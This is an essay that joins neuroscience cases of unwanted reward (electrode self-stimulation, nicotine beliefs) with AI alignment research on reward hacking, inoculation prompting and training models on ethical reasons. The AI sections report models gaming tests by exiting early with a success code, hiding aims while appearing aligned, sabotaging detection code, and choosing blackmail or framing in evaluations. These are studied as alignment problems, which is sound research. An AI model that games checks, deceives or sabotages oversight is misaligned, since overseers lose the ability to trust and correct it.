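A patient may see the losses clearly and want to stop gambling, but the drug can also affect the patient's judgment. According to the review of neuropsychiatric disorders, patients with these compulsions very often develop hypomania, a state of raised mood and energy. A hypomanic patient might approve of the gambling and then reject it after coming off the drug. To say which judgment is that of "the person on reflection", we have to decide which state gives the clearer view of the consequences. It is probably the state off the drug, but we couldn't determine that by measuring the patient's dopamine.

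### Patients who control an electrode

A rat that works for electrical stimulation can choose whether to press the lever, while a person can also ask someone to take the lever away.

In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with chronic pain whose doctors had placed an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to make the current stronger. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back.

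She fits Frankfurt's description of an unwilling addict unusually well, because her requests to her family were attempts to resist one of her own desires. The requests also show that her judgement against that desire came and went. Someone who saw her only when she was demanding the device back might have thought she endorsed the desire.

Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins (2012) discuss a patient who was less sure. He had an electrode in the nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. As his doctors raised the voltage to find a suitable setting, he became very happy. At the highest setting the happiness was overwhelming and he became anxious about losing control, so he and his doctor agreed on a lower one. Before he went home, he asked for a slightly higher voltage because he wanted to be a bit happier over the following weeks, but the doctor refused.

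The patient seems to have rejected the most intense stimulation while he was receiving it, then endorsed a moderate amount when he had time to think. He wasn't obviously wrong. The doctor had reasons to refuse, since the treatment was meant to relieve an illness, but that was the doctor's standard rather than the patient's.

Both are single cases, and neither electrode stimulated only dopamine neurons. They are good evidence that a person can reject a reward while working for it, but they don't show how often this happens.

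### What smokers believe about a cigarette

The cases so far involve approving or disapproving of what a learning signal produced, but judgement may also be able to change the signal itself. In *Belief about nicotine selectively modulates value and reward prediction error signals*, Gu, Lohrenz and colleagues (2015) had smokers smoke a cigarette before a brain scan and controlled what the smokers believed about the nicotine in it. During the scan, the smokers made a series of choices in a game. The researchers used a reinforcement learning model to calculate a value and a prediction error at each step, and looked for brain activity that varied with these numbers.

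Gu and colleagues report that when smokers believed a cigarette contained no nicotine, their striatum responded much less to value and prediction errors, and both had less influence on their choices. The researchers conclude that a belief can override the physical presence of nicotine.

A related experiment by the same group, *Belief about Nicotine Modulates Subjective Craving and Insula Activity in Deprived Smokers* (2016), tested 24 smokers four times each. Half of the cigarettes contained nicotine, and the researchers told the truth about half of each kind. After a nicotine cigarette, craving fell only when smokers believed it contained nicotine. Activity in the insula, a brain region involved in sensing the state of the body, followed the values in the game when smokers had been told "nicotine". Whether the cigarette actually contained nicotine made no significant difference to this activity.

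The evidence since then is supportive but indirect. *Nicotine-related beliefs induce dose-dependent responses in the human brain* (2024) reports that beliefs about how much nicotine a vape contained had graded effects on the brain. Its main result concerned the thalamus rather than prediction errors in the striatum, and its researchers included Xiaosi Gu, who led the earlier studies. In *Beliefs modulate the effects of drugs on the human brain*, Volkow and Baler describe a wider pattern consistent with those studies, in which drug users find a drug more pleasurable when they expect it. But the finding about prediction errors comes from one group with small samples, and brain scans don't measure dopamine directly. An unrelated laboratory would need to replicate the finding before anyone relied on it heavily.

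The smokers' beliefs were also about what was in the cigarette, not whether smoking was good for them. The experiments suggest that a belief can affect the learning signal, but they didn't test whether disapproval of smoking can. If it easily could, quitting would presumably be easier than it is.

### What a model learns from cheating

A version of the same problem arises when a language model's training rewards it for cheating. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to end the program early with a code that signals success, so the tests never ran.

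The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked about its goals, in half of its answers it reasoned about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. None of this behaviour had ever affected its reward. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

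MacDiarmid's group then added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time and was still rewarded for it, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%.

A likely explanation is that the model had read a lot of human writing in which people who cheat also lie and do harm. Training it to cheat against its instructions strengthens whatever in the network produces that sort of character. When the model has permission to cheat, cheating is no longer linked to lying and doing harm, just as punching an opponent in the ring does not make a boxer more likely to punch a neighbour.

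This doesn't conflict with the formal argument about reward sources, because the instructions are part of the state that the learning rule receives. The rule contains nothing about permission. The developers decided to add the line, and its meaning came from human text.

### Inoculation prompts

Two groups had already published this method for ordinary training on examples, calling it *inoculation prompting*. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would pick up both habits. When they put an instruction to speak Spanish before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English and often in capitals.

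Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. As with the action prediction error, the push towards each word is proportional to 1 minus its predicted probability. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The push towards Spanish is then about 0.99 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so training with the instruction does little to change how the model speaks in general. The capitals are surprising either way, so the model still learns them.

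The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Tan's team trained models on insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and odd tastes in art and music, and each kind of training made the models misbehave more broadly. An instruction during training that called the model malicious and evil removed most of the broad misbehaviour, but the models kept the narrow habit. The instruction's meaning mattered, since for the insecure code, a similar sentence that didn't mention any fault in the code had no such effect.

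Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, report that an instruction works better the more strongly it brings out the bad behaviour before training. Developers can therefore compare many instructions without training a model on each one. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the untrained model refused to follow them. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play a wicked adviser.

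The bad behaviour may also persist and reappear under certain instructions. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models trained with an inoculating sentence cheated almost every time when the sentence was present and almost never when it was absent. This is a good result for a developer who can control the instructions, but it means the models learned when to cheat rather than learning not to. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could bring back its broad misbehaviour, although they had never used that sentence in training.

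### Approval in words

If permission works because the model comes to see cheating as acceptable, teaching it that view in advance should also work. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Their training tasks were 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program would fail and the model had to cheat to pass. Afterwards they scored each model on ten measures of misbehaviour. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor the model. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking the law to gain a larger role.

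They first repeated MacDiarmid's main results. Models that learned to cheat became worse on these measures, and models that cheated with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. (Jose and Stastny mention that another group, which included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, had found no measurable benefit from permission, so the effect may depend on the model or the tasks.)

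Next the researchers trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this view. It described reward hacking favourably, defended the view in debates, and judged its own cheating answers more favourably. Then the researchers trained it to cheat, using instructions that did not give it permission to do so.

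The model that had seen the documents became more misaligned than the models that had not. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. The documents had already made the model somewhat worse on the blackmail test before it learned to cheat, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that test.

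The same kind of training did work when it taught the model something new. Another set of documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat, the model judged ethical questions by consequences much more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can more easily add a link between two ideas than break one the model has already learned from an enormous amount of text. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or better set of documents might have broken the existing link.

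This result is discouraging for anyone who wants to know what a model endorses. The model's statements passed every test of belief the researchers tried but were poor predictors of the effect of later rewards. People's statements can mislead too, but the woman with the electrode backed hers up by asking her family to take the device away.

Inoculation prompting also differs from human endorsement in its timing. A person who disowns a reward judges something they have already learned to want. With an inoculation prompt, the developers approve of the cheating before the model learns it, so the model has nothing to disown. The closest case of a model disowning a reward may be o3, which told METR that its exploit was not what the user intended. In this, o3 looks a little like an unwilling addict, but knowing that the user would object is different from wanting not to cheat, and METR's question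 could only show whether o3 knew.

### Teaching a model the reasons

Anthropic has also tried to teach models why some actions are wrong. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different sets of examples. They measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional situations where doing so could achieve a strong goal it had.

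| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | about 1% |

The examples in the second row show the right action in situations very like the test, but they helped surprisingly little. The advice in the last row was much less like the test, because the person rather than the AI had to decide what to do, and it needed far less text. As the last step in preparing this advice, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

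In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas Jose and Stastny rewarded the very behaviour they were trying to make harmless. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged this.

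Training on reasons is closer to human reflection than permission is, because a reason can apply to cases that nobody has listed. It is less clear whether the model adopts those reasons as its own. Kutasov's team found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, cautioned that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

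Lindsey (2026) also explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A written explanation of why a model refused a temptation may therefore leave out much of what led to the refusal, and researchers would have to look for a standard in the model's internal activity as well as in its answers.

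### Reward as evidence

In standard reinforcement learning, reward is both what teaches the learner and what the learner tries to get. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that in people different things play these two roles. If the reward we pursue were the innate signal that food, sex and the avoidance of pain produce, then love and science would only be ways of getting more of that signal, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced it. If reward were instead the achievement of our goals, it would be hard to explain how we learn new goals, since learning already needs something to aim at.

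De Font-Reaulx proposes that a reward signal is evidence about *basic value*, a hidden quantity that the mind estimates and tries to increase. Signals from the eye similarly help you estimate how far away a tree is, but your estimate is about the tree, not the signals. The taste of a doughnut is evidence about whether it is worth eating. Reading that it contains 600 calories is evidence too, and can make you want it less without another bite.

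The TD rule does not need to change. If the reward signal equals basic value on average, the learned values will settle at the right level under the usual assumptions, but they won't if the signal is systematically wrong. Someone whose basic value was healthy eating, but whose reward signal responded to sugar, would never learn the right values from that signal, however much they ate.

On this view, a reward from an electrode is like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know where it comes from. Suppose you think it equally likely that pressing a lever has value or has none. A strong reward signal follows 90% of presses if the lever has value and 10% if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, one such signal raises the probability that it has value to

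(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If you learn that an electrode produces the signal on every press, whether or not the lever has value, then the signal is 100% likely in both cases, and the probability that the lever has value stays at 0.5. The signal is no evidence of the lever's value, so a rational agent has no reason to seek more of it.

This is an attractive account of how someone could disown a reward without a second reward system to overrule the first. But it depends heavily on the last step, where you learn that the signal would have come anyway. To discount the signal, you need a view about what reward is supposed to be evidence of and when it goes wrong, and knowing the signal's physical cause doesn't give you one. Sugar and nicotine both act on the brain through known chemical pathways, and a smoker who could describe every step for nicotine might still count the result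 as a real benefit of smoking. More reward signals can't supply the needed view either if they are wrong in the same way. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that learning succeeds only with a suitable model and evidence that does not systematically mislead.

The theory also leaves open what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as a quantity that strengthens or weakens motivation. In one example, Kurt pursues holiness, and we could explain everything he does even if nothing in the world were holy. An agent could therefore estimate its basic value perfectly and still pursue something that another person or a machine's designer would reject.

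A person who has recognised an illusion may go on seeing it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after you have measured them. An unwilling addict may be in a similar position, convinced that the drug's reward is no evidence of anything good but still craving the drug as strongly as before.
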